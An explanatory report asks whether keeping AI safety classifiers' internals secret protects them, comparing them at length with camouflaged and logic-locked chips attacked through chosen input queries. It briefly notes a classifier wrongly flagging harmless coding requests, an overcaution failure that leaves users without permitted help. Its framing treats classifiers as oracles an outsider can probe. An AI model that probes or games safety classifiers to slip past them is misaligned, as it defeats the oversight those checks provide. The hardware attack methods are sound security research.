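# Does keeping an AI safety classifier's internals secret protect it? A comparison with camouflaged chips

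## Secrecy as a defence, and what an outsider can learn by asking

A safety classifier is a model, or part of one, that judges whether a request to an AI system or the system's reply is harmful, and can have it blocked. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their main models to stop people from getting help with, for instance, weapons or cyberattacks. They generally keep the workings private, so an outsider cannot read the classifier's parameters or see how close a harmless request came to being refused. But anyone with an account can send a request, see whether an answer comes back, and then try a different one. How much does secrecy protect a classifier that outsiders can test in this way?

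When a classifier intervenes, the user sees a fairly specific message. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, reproduces it. The message contains the word "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber", and one sentence of explanation, but no number. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists models from the Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines whose classifiers can decline a request in this way.

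Chip designers faced a similar question earlier. They disguised parts of a chip's circuitry to make it harder to copy, and assumed the disguise would hold better if outsiders could not read or set the chip's internal memory. El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara (2017) tested that assumption in *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access*. This report compares classifiers with camouflaged chips because their study is the best-documented attempt to measure how much protection this kind of secrecy gives.

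In both cases the outsider has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see what happens in between. A query is one input, or one sequence of inputs sent in order. An oracle is a working copy of the hidden system that answers whatever queries the outsider sends. *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) uses the word in this sense for a functioning chip held by someone who has only an incomplete plan of it. An oracle is useful because the outsider chooses the queries and can use each answer to choose the next one.

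### What three old principles allow to stay secret

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design or workings to keep it safe. Security engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism, and that criticism goes back to military ciphers.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the material part of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices), not of the key, the short piece of information that two correspondents share. His third requirement is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written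 notes and change it at will.

Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. If many officers carry a secret codebook, the enemy may capture it in any battle, so an army that depends on one has to restrict coded messages to its commanders-in-chief. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. He also thought open teaching would make the cipher safer, since officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give away good keys. He wrote that an army must be free to change its keys, but would be wrong to count on doing so throughout a long campaign.

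Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, turned the same idea into a formal assumption. In the model that Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), built, a cipher is a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, one for each possible key. The sender chooses key i and turns the message M into the coded text E:

E = TᵢM

Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose.

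Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, although real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He replied that the model can cover an enemy who cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, by treating the choice of type as part of the key. He also argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer should expect the enemy to work out the system eventually.

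Shannon's treatment also shows why a large number of possibilities offers little protection by itself. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet Shannon estimated that roughly thirty letters of intercepted English are enough to leave a single plausible solution, because each letter rules out many keys at once. The initial number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to how quickly observations will eliminate them. Shannon's analysis assumes an enemy who only intercepts messages, whereas someone with an oracle can choose what to observe.

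The third statement comes from computing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included "open design" among their principles for protecting stored information, meaning that the design should not be secret. Protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. They add that many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, which matters to anyone who has to trust a system built by someone else.

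All three versions keep the key secret, but they differ on whether the rest of the system may be secret too. Kerckhoffs wanted the method taught publicly, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a design that was not secret. Shannon's version is a planning assumption, so a designer can satisfy it and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements: any secret is a point where a system can break, so designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

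### Keys, designs and states

That rule suggests sorting secrets by what happens after they leak.

A key, such as a password, is small, and its owner can change it. If someone steals it, the owner can choose a new one without rebuilding the system it protects. A product's design, by contrast, is large and present in every copy, and replacing it means rebuilding the product. If someone learns the design from one copy, all the others lose their protection too, and there is no quick way to restore it.

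The old principles do not cover a third thing a maker can hide, the internal state, which is whatever the system holds in its memory at a given moment. Each state is short-lived, so what a chip's memory held a thousandth of a second ago is worth very little to a thief. The ability to read or set the state at will has lasting value, because it gives a much closer view of the design. Blocking access to the state therefore protects the design, but only to the extent that the design is hard to work out from inputs and outputs alone.

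### A camouflaged chip

A digital chip consists of logic gates, tiny circuits that each compute a simple function of their inputs. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and a NOR gate outputs 1 only when both are 0. Commercial reverse-engineering firms can etch a chip away layer by layer, photograph it under a microscope and reconstruct its netlist, the list of its gates and the wires between them. A competitor with the netlist can copy the design. To prevent that, designers replace some gates with camouflaged gates, whose physical layout does not reveal which function they compute. The netlist reconstructed from the photographs is then missing the functions of those gates.

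El Massad and colleagues assume an attacker who buys two copies of the chip, takes one apart to get the incomplete netlist, and keeps the other running as an oracle. With k camouflaged gates and t possible functions for each, there are tᵏ candidates for the complete netlist. Thirty-two gates that might each be NAND or NOR give 2³², or about 4.3 billion. One could call this a 32-bit key by Shannon's first reply, but it is a poor key because every chip of that model has the same one and the maker cannot change it after the chips have shipped, so in practice it behaves like part of the design.

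Most real chips are sequential circuits, which have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Flip-flops hold this memory, one bit each. Because memory makes a chip hard to test for faults, designers add a scan chain, test wiring that lets a user set and read the stored bits. An attacker can use the scan chain to treat those bits as extra inputs and outputs, and so study the chip as though it had no memory. A designer worried about theft can lock the scan chain against ordinary users, which leaves the attacker with only the normal input and output pins.

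### A model with a classifier in front of it

A safety classifier reads text or an image and computes a score, a number for how strongly the input resembles something the company prohibits. The company sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any input that scores above it. A user can observe the verdict, which is whether the input was flagged. The classifier's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine the score each input gets.

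Some classifiers show their scores. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes a free tool that developers can use to screen content in their own applications. For each category of harm, the tool returns a verdict and a score between 0 and 1. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, which the tool flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The response doesn't include the thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks the company to add them because developers otherwise have to guess the cutoff. Anthropic's refusal message includes the verdict and a category but no score.

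A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more innocent ones. Switching to a stricter classifier involves the same trade-off. Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Honest users therefore have requests flagged too, and have their own reasons for wanting to know why.

A classifier is harder than the chip to sort into keys, designs and states. The threshold resembles a key because it is a single number that the company can change in a moment, but authorised users don't need it to get in. The weights are closer to a design, though unlike gates in silicon, they sit on the company's own computers, and the company can retrain them.

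### Why one input may reveal nothing

Locking the scan chain changes what an outsider has to do, and a very small machine is enough to show how. Suppose it stores a single bit, s, so that it has two states, and that a reset button puts the bit at 0. At each step the user sends an input x, which is 0 or 1. The machine outputs 1 if x and s are both 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. It then replaces the stored bit with a new one, which a camouflaged gate g computes from the input and the old bit:

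output = x AND s

new s = g(x, s)

The outsider has photographed the machine and knows all of this except which type of gate g is. The two candidates are an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

Try a single input. After a reset the stored bit is 0, so the output is 0 for either value of x and for either candidate. The outsider could press reset and send one input a million times over without learning anything about the gate. Sequences of two inputs do better, though only one of the four does:

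| Inputs after reset | Outputs if g is AND | Outputs if g is OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

After the first 1, the stored bit is 1 if the gate is an OR and 0 if it is an AND, but the output is the same in both cases. The second 1 makes the difference visible in the output. With a working scan chain, the outsider could send a single 1 and read the stored bit directly.

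El Massad and colleagues illustrate the point with a standard test circuit called s27, which has four inputs, one output and three flip-flops. In their version, two of the gates are camouflaged, and each may be a NAND or a NOR. Resetting the circuit and applying one input pattern gives an output of 0 whatever the gates are. A suitable sequence of two patterns gives a final output of 1 only if the first gate is a NAND and the second is a NOR.

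They give two reasons why losing the scan chain makes the outsider's work harder. The outsider can no longer set the circuit directly to a revealing state and has to get it there with ordinary inputs, but whether those inputs work may depend on the gates the outsider is trying to identify. In the toy machine, if g is an AND gate, no sequence of inputs will change the stored bit from 0. The outsider also has to calculate what the memory would contain under each candidate, since only the final outputs are visible. Both tasks can quickly become harder as the memory grows. Three flip-flops allow eight states and forty allow more than a trillion, and the state that distinguishes two candidates may be many steps from the reset.

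## How chosen input sequences recovered a chip whose internal state was hidden

*Design-for-Trust Techniques*, a guide to chip protection from a research group at NYU Abu Dhabi, explains that camouflaged gates are bigger and slower than ordinary gates and use more power. Designers can therefore practically disguise only a few gates. One common disguise is the dummy contact, which looks in a photograph like a connection between two layers of the chip but doesn't join them. An attacker who can't distinguish dummy contacts from real ones can't tell which function the gate computes.

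A few disguised gates therefore have to provide a lot of protection, and gates chosen at random don't. The attacker can often find an input that makes a disguised gate's output visible at one of the chip's output pins, then work out the gate's function from a working chip. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues proposed choosing gates that interfere with one another, so that the attacker can't see the effect of one without accounting for the others. They argued that the attacker would then have to try the combinations of gate functions one by one, which could take thousands of years.

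### The earlier attack, which used the scan chain

Two years later, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara took only minutes to identify the camouflaged gates. In *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), they used the same test circuits as Rajendran's group and the same method of choosing which gates to camouflage. In their conference slides, they estimated that trying every combination would take 10¹³ years, compared with 50 minutes for their own method.

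The attacker uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The solver finds an input on which two of the remaining candidates would give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip, discards every candidate whose output doesn't match the chip's, and repeats. One output can rule out many candidates, and in practice the attacker needed surprisingly few inputs.

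The 2015 attack works directly on circuits without memory, but for chips with memory it assumed a working scan chain. In the small test circuit s27, the scan chain lets the attacker treat the four input pins and three flip-flops as seven inputs, which gives only 2⁷ = 128 possible input patterns. El Massad and colleagues show that two of these patterns are enough to identify both camouflaged gates, one pattern for each gate.

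### Why designers expected a locked scan chain to help

Chip makers can't easily do without scan chains. Hély, Rosenfeld and Karri's survey *Security Challenges During VLSI Test* points out that a fault the tests miss may later become a security flaw. But testing requires observing and controlling a chip's internal state, while security often requires preventing both. The survey calls scan features potentially "a very powerful tool for reverse engineering". A common compromise is to use the scan chain in the factory and then disable it, either permanently by blowing a fuse or reversibly with a key or password, though this can make later maintenance awkward.

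The 2015 attack made this compromise more attractive, because it does not work on a chip with memory if the scan chain is locked. Other researchers had responded to the attack by designing camouflage for which wrong candidates match the real chip on almost every input, so an attacker has to apply an enormous number of inputs to find the differences. But a thief who settles for a wrong candidate gets a copy that nearly always works. Locking the scan chain seemed to offer protection without that drawback. The 2017 study by El Massad and colleagues was the first to attack camouflaged chips with memory using only the ordinary pins.

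The attacker in the study again has the incomplete netlist and a working chip. They also know which functions each camouflaged gate might compute and can reset the chip to the same starting state before every query.

### What a sequence reveals in s27

Without the scan chain, resetting s27 and trying each of its 16 input patterns reveals nothing about the gates, since the output is always 0. The two-pattern sequence in the study does separate the four candidates:

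| First camouflaged gate | Second camouflaged gate | Output after first pattern | Output after second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | NOR | 0 | 1 |
| NAND | NAND | 0 | 0 |
| NOR | NOR | 0 | 0 |
| NOR | NAND | 0 | 0 |

The chip in the example has a NAND and a NOR, so its final output is 1 and a single query rules out the other three candidates. On a chip with different gates, the same sequence would output 0, which would rule out only one candidate, and the attacker would have to look for another sequence. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends partly on which gates are hidden.

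### When a candidate counts as correct

Let R(I) be the outputs of the real chip when the attacker resets it and applies the input sequence I, and let Cₓ(I) be the outputs that the netlist would give if every camouflaged gate had the function that candidate X assigns to it. For a chip with l flip-flops, which can be in 2ˡ different states, El Massad and colleagues call X correct if

Cₓ(I) = R(I) for every input sequence I of length 2ˡ

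Two different assignments can produce circuits that always behave the same way, so a correct candidate may differ from the original in some of its gates and still give a thief a working copy.

An attacker can't check this condition by trying every sequence. Even s27 has 16 possible input patterns at each of eight steps, which makes 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, sequences of the required length. The test circuit b14, which implements part of the VIPER processor, has 245 flip-flops, so a single sequence of the required length would have 2²⁴⁵ steps, roughly 6 × 10⁷³.

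The attacker instead looks for a discriminating set, a set of input sequences whose answers leave only correct candidates. A set S is discriminating if, for every candidate X,

Cₓ(I) = R(I) for every I in S implies that X is correct

For the s27 chip in the example, the single two-pattern sequence is a discriminating set by itself. Many chips need several sequences, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones. The attacker also needs a way to tell when the set is complete.

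### Finding the next sequence

A SAT solver handles a formula of fixed size, whereas the attacker now has to reason about what a circuit might do over many steps. El Massad and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether some property always holds. To save time, they first ran it in a bounded form, which considers only sequences up to a chosen length. The procedure works as follows:

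1. The attacker sets a length limit and runs the model checker. It searches for two candidates that both fit every answer so far, and for a sequence within the limit on which those two would give different outputs.
2. If the search succeeds, the attacker resets the working chip, applies the sequence and records the outputs.
3. The attacker discards every candidate that predicted something else, then goes back to step 1.
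4. If the search fails, the attacker runs up to three tests to find out whether the set of sequences is already discriminating. If none of them succeeds, the attacker raises the limit and goes back to step 1.

Each query always eliminates at least one candidate, since two candidates predicted different outputs and the chip's output can match only one of them. It may also eliminate millions of others. The attacker never has to list the candidates one at a time, because each answer becomes a new constraint and the model checker considers only candidates that satisfy all the constraints.

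The model checker works with two simulated copies of the circuit, each with its own candidate filled in. Both copies start from the reset state and receive the same inputs. The checker tries to prove that their outputs will always match. If they can differ, it returns a counterexample containing the two candidates and an input sequence that makes the outputs differ. That sequence becomes the next query for the real chip.

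On s27, an attacker who starts with a limit of one input pattern per sequence learns nothing, because every pattern applied alone gives an output of 0. When the limit is raised to two, the attacker can apply the two-pattern sequence. The working chip's final output is then 1, which rules out every candidate except the correct one.

### Knowing when to stop

A failed search in step 4 doesn't show that the remaining candidates are correct, because a longer sequence might still separate them. The three stopping tests address this, and El Massad and colleagues put the two they expected to be quicker first.

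The unique completion test checks whether only one candidate assignment remains. The real chip's assignment always fits the chip's outputs, so if only one candidate remains, it must be the real assignment.

Several candidates can also survive because the differences between them have no effect. For example, if the same wire feeds both inputs of a camouflaged gate, a NAND and a NOR would both output the opposite of the wire's value. No query could distinguish them, and the thief wouldn't need to. The combinational equivalence test detects such cases by checking whether all the surviving candidates give the same output and next state for every input in every state.

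That condition is sufficient but can be stricter than necessary. Suppose two different wires feed the gate but carry equal values in every state the chip can reach after a reset. The NAND and the NOR would then behave differently only in states the chip never enters, so the combinational equivalence test would fail even though both candidates are correct.

The unbounded model check also covers this case. It searches for a distinguishing sequence of any length and succeeds only if none exists. Its result is conclusive, but the search can be very slow. On one version of the circuit s5378, the combinational equivalence test succeeded quickly, while an unbounded check of the same question was still running after several hours.

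### How hard the calculations can get

El Massad and colleagues also analysed how hard the attacker's calculations could become as circuits grow. They separated the problem of finding a candidate that fits the recorded answers from the problem of deciding whether the sequences used so far form a discriminating set.

Deciding whether a fitting candidate exists is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A candidate for 32 gates with two options each takes only 32 bits to write down. A computer can check it by simulating the completed circuit on each recorded input sequence and comparing the outputs with the recorded ones.

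Deciding whether a set is discriminating is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. The proof uses an algorithm that takes pairs of candidates one at a time and, for each pair that fits the recorded answers, checks whether the two disagree on some further sequence. There may be a huge number of pairs, but the computer can reuse the same memory for each. The published proof considers further sequences of length l, although the paper's definition of a correct candidate requires length 2ˡ. The result still holds, because a computer can search for a long sequence without storing all of it.

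*Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* had shown that the second problem is co-NP-complete for memoryless circuits. If a set of inputs is not discriminating for such a circuit, there is always a short proof, which consists of two surviving candidates and one input on which they differ. When the circuit's state is hidden, the proof may have to include a very long sequence of inputs.

Every problem in co-NP is also in PSPACE, so the 2017 result is consistent with the hidden-state version being harder but doesn't prove it. El Massad and colleagues showed that the problem belongs to PSPACE, not that it is among the hardest problems there. They used the result mainly to choose a tool. Model checking is a standard PSPACE problem, so they could translate the attacker's question into a form that existing software accepts. They still had to test how long that software would take on realistic circuits.

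### Results on sixteen circuits

The attack program was about 700 lines of C++ built around an existing model checker called NuSMV. El Massad and colleagues ran it on a server processor, using circuits from two public benchmark collections. The experiments started from published netlists, so they did not include etching and photographing a real chip.

The main experiment used ten camouflaged versions of each of 16 circuits, with 32 gates chosen at random for each version. Each of these gates could be a NAND or a NOR, so every version had 2³² candidates. The attack recovered a correct candidate in 135 of the 160 runs. It solved all ten versions of 12 circuits, and the 25 failures came from the other four.

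The results for eight of the circuits show how much they varied. The last three columns cover successful runs only:

| Circuit | Gates | Flip-flops | Input / output pins | Runs solved | Sequences needed | Longest sequence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s344 | 160 | 15 | 9 / 11 | 10 of 10 | 3–5 | 10 steps | 11–37 seconds |
| s382 | 158 | 21 | 3 / 6 | 10 of 10 | 25–36 | 60 steps | 1–11 hours |
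| s526 | 193 | 21 | 3 / 6 | 10 of 10 | 29–39 | 120 steps | 11–39 hours |
| s400 | 162 | 21 | 3 / 6 | 7 of 10 | 18–34 | 90 steps | 1.4 hours–6 days |
| s444 | 181 | 21 | 3 / 6 | 7 of 10 | 16–35 | 90 steps | 1–15 hours |
| s5378 | 2,779 | 179 | 35 / 49 | 1 of 10 | 7 | 30 steps | 23 minutes |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 228 | 19 / 22 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| b14 | 5,678 | 245 | 32 / 54 | 10 of 10 | 14–21 | 10 steps | 4–9.5 hours |

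The attack's clearest success was against the processor circuit b14, one of the largest circuits in the study. It solved every version with 14 to 21 input sequences. If each answer had been a single bit, an attacker would generally have needed at least 32 queries to identify one of 2³² candidates. Fewer were enough here because the attacker sees all 54 of b14's output pins at every step.

The attack took hours, almost all of them spent computing which input sequences to send and when to stop. The 21 sequences had at most ten steps each, so they contained no more than 210 input patterns, which a chip running at a million steps per second would process in about a fifth of a millisecond. Only a very strict limit on the number of queries would have hindered this attack.

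Of the 135 successful runs, 128 ended because only one candidate was left. Six needed the unbounded model check, and one ended with the combinational equivalence test.

Choosing the gates more carefully made little difference. When the gates were chosen by the method Rajendran and colleagues had proposed, the attack solved 14 of the 16 circuits, failing only on s5378 and s9234. That method always picks the same gates for a given circuit, so there was only one version of each circuit to test.

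Hiding more gates did not stop the attack on s1196, the only circuit on which this was tested. Between 32 and 256 of its 529 gates were camouflaged, and at 256 there are about 10⁷⁷ candidates. The attack succeeded in every run. It needed more input sequences as the number of hidden gates rose, but no sequence was longer than ten steps.

### The circuits that held out

The strongest evidence for locking the scan chain comes from the circuits s5378 and s9234. The 2015 attack, which could use the scan chain, solved both. The slides by El Massad and colleagues list 56 camouflaged gates in s5378 and 79 in s9234 for that attack. Two years later, the new attack had no scan access and solved one of ten versions of s5378 and none of s9234, even though each version had only 32 camouflaged gates.

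A third circuit, s38584, is missing from the results because every attempt to attack it crashed. It has more than 19,000 gates and 1,452 flip-flops, and the authors presume that the problem was too large for NuSMV. The 2015 attack had solved this circuit too, with 128 camouflaged gates and a working scan chain. If the crashes count as failures, the attack's success rate is somewhat lower than 135 out of 160.

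The partial resistance of s400 and s444 is harder to explain, since both are small. El Massad and colleagues suggest that the reason is their small number of input and output pins. Each has 21 flip-flops but only three inputs and six outputs, so an attacker may need many steps to reach a revealing state and make its effects visible. The successful runs used long input sequences, which fits this explanation.

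It can't be the whole explanation, though. The circuits s382 and s526 have exactly the same numbers of pins and flip-flops, and the attack solved all ten versions of each, although some runs on s526 took more than a day. The ratio of pins to flip-flops doesn't explain the results for the larger circuits either, since it is higher in s5378, where the attack nearly always failed, than in b14, where the attack always succeeded. The wiring inside a circuit and the choice of hidden gates evidently matter as well. The paper gives no rule for predicting whether locking the scan chain will protect a particular chip.

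Many of the failed runs still identified most of the camouflaged gates. If every remaining candidate assigns the same function to a gate, the attacker knows that gate's function. All six unsuccessful runs on s400 and s444 identified 30 of the 32 camouflaged gates, leaving at most four candidates. The nine unsuccessful runs on s5378 each identified between 21 and 29. With 29 gates known, the other three have two possible functions each, so at most eight candidates remain (the paper gives 16). With 21 known, up to 2,048 of the original 4.3 billion candidates could remain. The paper doesn't give these figures for s9234.

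These near misses make it hard to tell what a failed run means in practice. A run counts as successful only if the program can prove that its answer is correct. A thief with four candidates left could build and test all four, and some of them might be correct already. But one wrong gate may ruin a copy, and the fault may appear only after a long and unusual series of inputs.

The failures also depend on the software. The study gives no time limit for the unsuccessful runs and doesn't show that a better program would have failed too. In *DFSSD*, a 2020 proposal for a defence against this kind of attack, Roshanisefat, Kamali and colleagues write that the original implementation does not scale to larger circuits, but that other researchers had since improved it. Attacks on chips with hidden state still took far longer than attacks on memoryless circuits, an increase that *KC2*, a later paper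 on speeding up such attacks on hidden state, describes as drastic.

El Massad and colleagues call their evidence "mixed". Their attack solved most of the circuits, including a large one, without access to the internal state, but they conclude that withholding scan access seems to have made two circuits, s5378 and s9234, more secure. They recommend further research into camouflage designed from the start to exploit the fact that the attacker can't see or set the chip's memory.

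## What later chip defences added

Much of the dispute after 2017 concerned logic locking, a close relative of camouflage. A locked chip contains extra gates controlled by a secret key and works properly only with the right key. In the simplest version, the designer adds a gate that passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. The designer loads the key into protected memory after manufacture. Locking can therefore hide a design from the factory as well as from buyers, as *KC2* points out, whereas camouflage works only against buyers.

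As with camouflage, the attacker has a working chip and the netlist, which may now have leaked from the factory. They lack the k-bit key, which has 2ᵏ possible values. In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published an attack on locked chips, known in the locking literature as the SAT attack. Like the 2015 attack on camouflage, it uses a SAT solver to choose each query.

A locked chip's wiring determines which keys work, so after a leak the maker can't replace the key any more easily than a set of camouflaged gates. A locking key therefore resembles the kind of secret Kerckhoffs allowed, but lacks the ease of replacement he required.

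### Scrambling the scan chain

On a chip with memory, the SAT attack needs a working scan chain. Some designers therefore scrambled the scan chain instead of disabling it. They put key-controlled gates between the flip-flops to invert some of the bits on their way in and out. Someone with the key can still test the chip, but anyone else loads and reads garbled data.

*DynUnlock* (Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2020) lists four scan defences published between January 2018 and May 2019. Researchers had broken all four by early 2020. *ScanSAT* (Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues, 2019) broke two of them, *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues, 2019) broke another, and *DynUnlock* broke the last. In each case the attacker had a working chip and the full netlist, including the positions of the key gates, and only the key or the number that generated it was secret.

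| Defence published | How it protected the scan chain | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | A fixed key scrambles the data | Alrahis and colleagues recovered the 128-bit key in every test |
| May 2018 | The chip blocks read-out when the data could reveal the key | Limaye and colleagues recovered about 95% of the key bits on average |
| September 2018 | The scrambling key changes after a set number of test patterns | Alrahis and colleagues recovered all 128 secret bits in 18 of 20 tests, and all but 2 and 9 bits in the other two |
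| May 2019 | The scrambling key changes at every clock cycle | Limaye and Sinanoglu recovered the 128-bit secret on all ten circuits, each in under seven minutes |

Changing the key added little protection because the successive keys weren't independent. A small circuit on the chip generated all of them from one secret starting number, called the seed. The attacker could read that circuit's structure from the netlist, so every output from the chip gave information about the seed, whichever key was in use. A 128-bit key that changed every cycle therefore still depended on one fixed 128-bit secret. Lengthening the key didn't help much either. With keys of up to 368 bits, Limaye and Sinanoglu always narrowed the seed to 16 or fewer possibilities, and no run took longer than 23 hours.

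Neither attack worked on chips that scramble their scan data with a proper cipher, or against physical unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. A cipher takes up extra space and power, so Limaye and Sinanoglu think it is practical only for chips that already contain one. Alrahis and colleagues mention doubts about the reliability of physical unclonable functions.

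Alrahis and colleagues tested whether a scrambled scan chain could protect an otherwise weak lock, as some designers had hoped. They combined a 128-bit scrambling key with a 128-bit locking key. Their attack recovered the keys on all four circuits, although the slowest run took almost 20 hours. They concluded that a designer still needs a lock that can withstand the SAT attack by itself.

### Blocking only half of the access

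The defence of May 2018 blocked reading from the scan chain when that could have revealed the locking key. It did not scramble anything, and it still let a tester load data, which is useful for finding faults. Limaye and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by loading data to control much of the chip's state and watching the effects at the ordinary output pins. They recovered almost every key bit in most of their tests.

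Their proposed repair also blocks loading while the chip holds its real key. They report that it adds 1.65% to the chip's area on average, compared with 5.15% for the original defence, and leaves fault testing about as thorough. They claim that it withstands all attacks on logic locking, but every attack in their summary comparison needs some use of the scan chain or searches the netlist for the lock. The repair leaves the attacker with only the ordinary pins, roughly the position El Massad and colleagues studied in 2017, so how well it works depends on what an attacker can do with those pins.

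### How far the ordinary pins can take an attacker

*KC2* (2019) made recovery through the ordinary pins about a hundred times faster across its test circuits, and "significantly" narrowed the gap between chips with and without memory. Some of the protection that hidden state seemed to give in 2017 was therefore due to slow attack software.

Other researchers objected that attacks of this kind do not suit realistic chips. Alrahis and colleagues point out that attacks without scan access need a fairly high ratio of pins to flip-flops. Real chips are unlikely to have such a ratio, because designers can add millions of gates much more easily than they can add pins around the chip's edge. Kalanadhabhatta, Anumandla and colleagues also say the method does not apply to realistic circuits, in *Secure Scan Design with a Novel Methodology of Scan Camouflaging*.

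There is some evidence for this objection. The processor circuit b14, which the 2017 attack always solved, has about one pin for every three flip-flops. The larger circuit b19, which Alrahis and colleagues used in their own tests, has 54 pins and 6,642 flip-flops, or one pin for every 123. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes a team that attacked locked chips without scan access and had to represent the circuit once for every time step, which made the attack exponentially more complex. But the objection is still a prediction, because both groups of researchers based it on the 2017 study and did not themselves try to attack a realistic chip through its ordinary pins. In that study, the ratio of pins to flip-flops was a poor guide to which of the larger circuits would resist the attack.

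Kalanadhabhatta and colleagues proposed camouflaging the scan chain. Each protected flip-flop gets a second, fake scan connection, so that someone with photographs of the chip can't tell which wires form the real chain. In their tests this slowed the chip by at most 2.2%. The evidence for its security is weaker, because they argued by counting equations and unknowns and did not report running an attack. They also concede that an attacker could solve the equations in their small example. They rely partly on the argument that the solution might not match the real wiring exactly, but a thief who wants a working copy may not need an exact match.

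### Many queries or many errors

Some locking schemes, like some camouflage, make wrong candidates match the real chip on almost every input. In SARLock and Anti-SAT, for example, each wrong key gives a wrong output for only one input pattern, so the attacker learns very little from each answer.

The drawback follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a wrong key gives wrong outputs on a fraction ε of all inputs. A random query exposes it with probability ε, so

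average number of random queries needed to expose the key = 1/ε

If a wrong key gives an incorrect output on one input in 2²⁰, exposing it takes about a million queries on average. But that key still gives the right output on more than 99.999% of inputs, so making a wrong key harder to detect also makes it more useful to a thief.

An attacker who chooses queries carefully can expose any particular wrong key much faster. But a 20-bit lock has about a million wrong keys, so if each query eliminates only one, finding the exact key still takes about a million queries. The attacker may prefer to stop early. In *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called AppSAT that stops once it has a key with a low enough error rate. They note that, against locks of this kind, such a key can cause almost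 no errors in normal use.

Whether a few errors matter depends on the product. With the wrong key, the chip in this example would make about one mistake a second if it processed a million random inputs a second. That could make a processor unusable but might go unnoticed in a video chip. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* examined circuits for applications that tolerate small errors, such as neural network accelerators, and found that an incorrectly unlocked circuit could still give acceptable results.

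Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, found that none of the recent schemes that raised the number of queries an attacker needs produced enough errors. Designers had mostly responded by combining such a scheme with a second one that causes many errors. Even then, the attacker may be able to remove the errors that matter and tolerate the rest.

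Attackers also found ways to break these locks without queries. According to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), researchers did so by examining the netlist, where the added circuitry left traces of the secret key. Requiring many queries protected only against attackers who relied on them.

### Several keys, extra inputs and a changing mask

By 2025 some designers had concluded that the weakness was having a single key. *K-Gate Lock* (Lopez and Rezaei, 2025) proposed a lock that needs different keys for different inputs. *Cute-Lock* (Lopez and Rezaei, 2025) made the required key depend on the clock, so a user has to supply several keys in the right order. A wrong key sends the chip into a wrong state. The secret in both schemes is the set of keys and when to use each one, and the attacker again has the netlist and a working chip.

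None of the attacks Lopez and Rezaei tried found the correct keys for Cute-Lock or K-Gate Lock. The attacks on Cute-Lock included KC2, which needs no scan access. But the attack programs were designed to find one fixed key, and they found it when Lopez and Rezaei gave every key in a scheme the same value. Lopez and Rezaei themselves attribute the failure of existing attacks on K-Gate Lock to this single-key limit. They estimate that for an attacker who knows about the multiple keys, the work grows as 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ, where m is the number of key bits and n the number of inputs, but they did not build such an attack to test the estimate.

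The history of scrambled scan chains is a reason for caution about changing keys. They resisted the standard attack until someone expressed the whole series of keys as a function of one seed. An attacker can also treat a fixed sequence of keys as one longer key. Lopez and Rezaei locked the small circuit s27 with the keys 1, 3, 2 and 0, each of which fits in two bits, so the sequence amounts to a single eight-bit secret. They themselves criticise an earlier two-key scheme because an attacker can reduce it to one longer key in a similar way.

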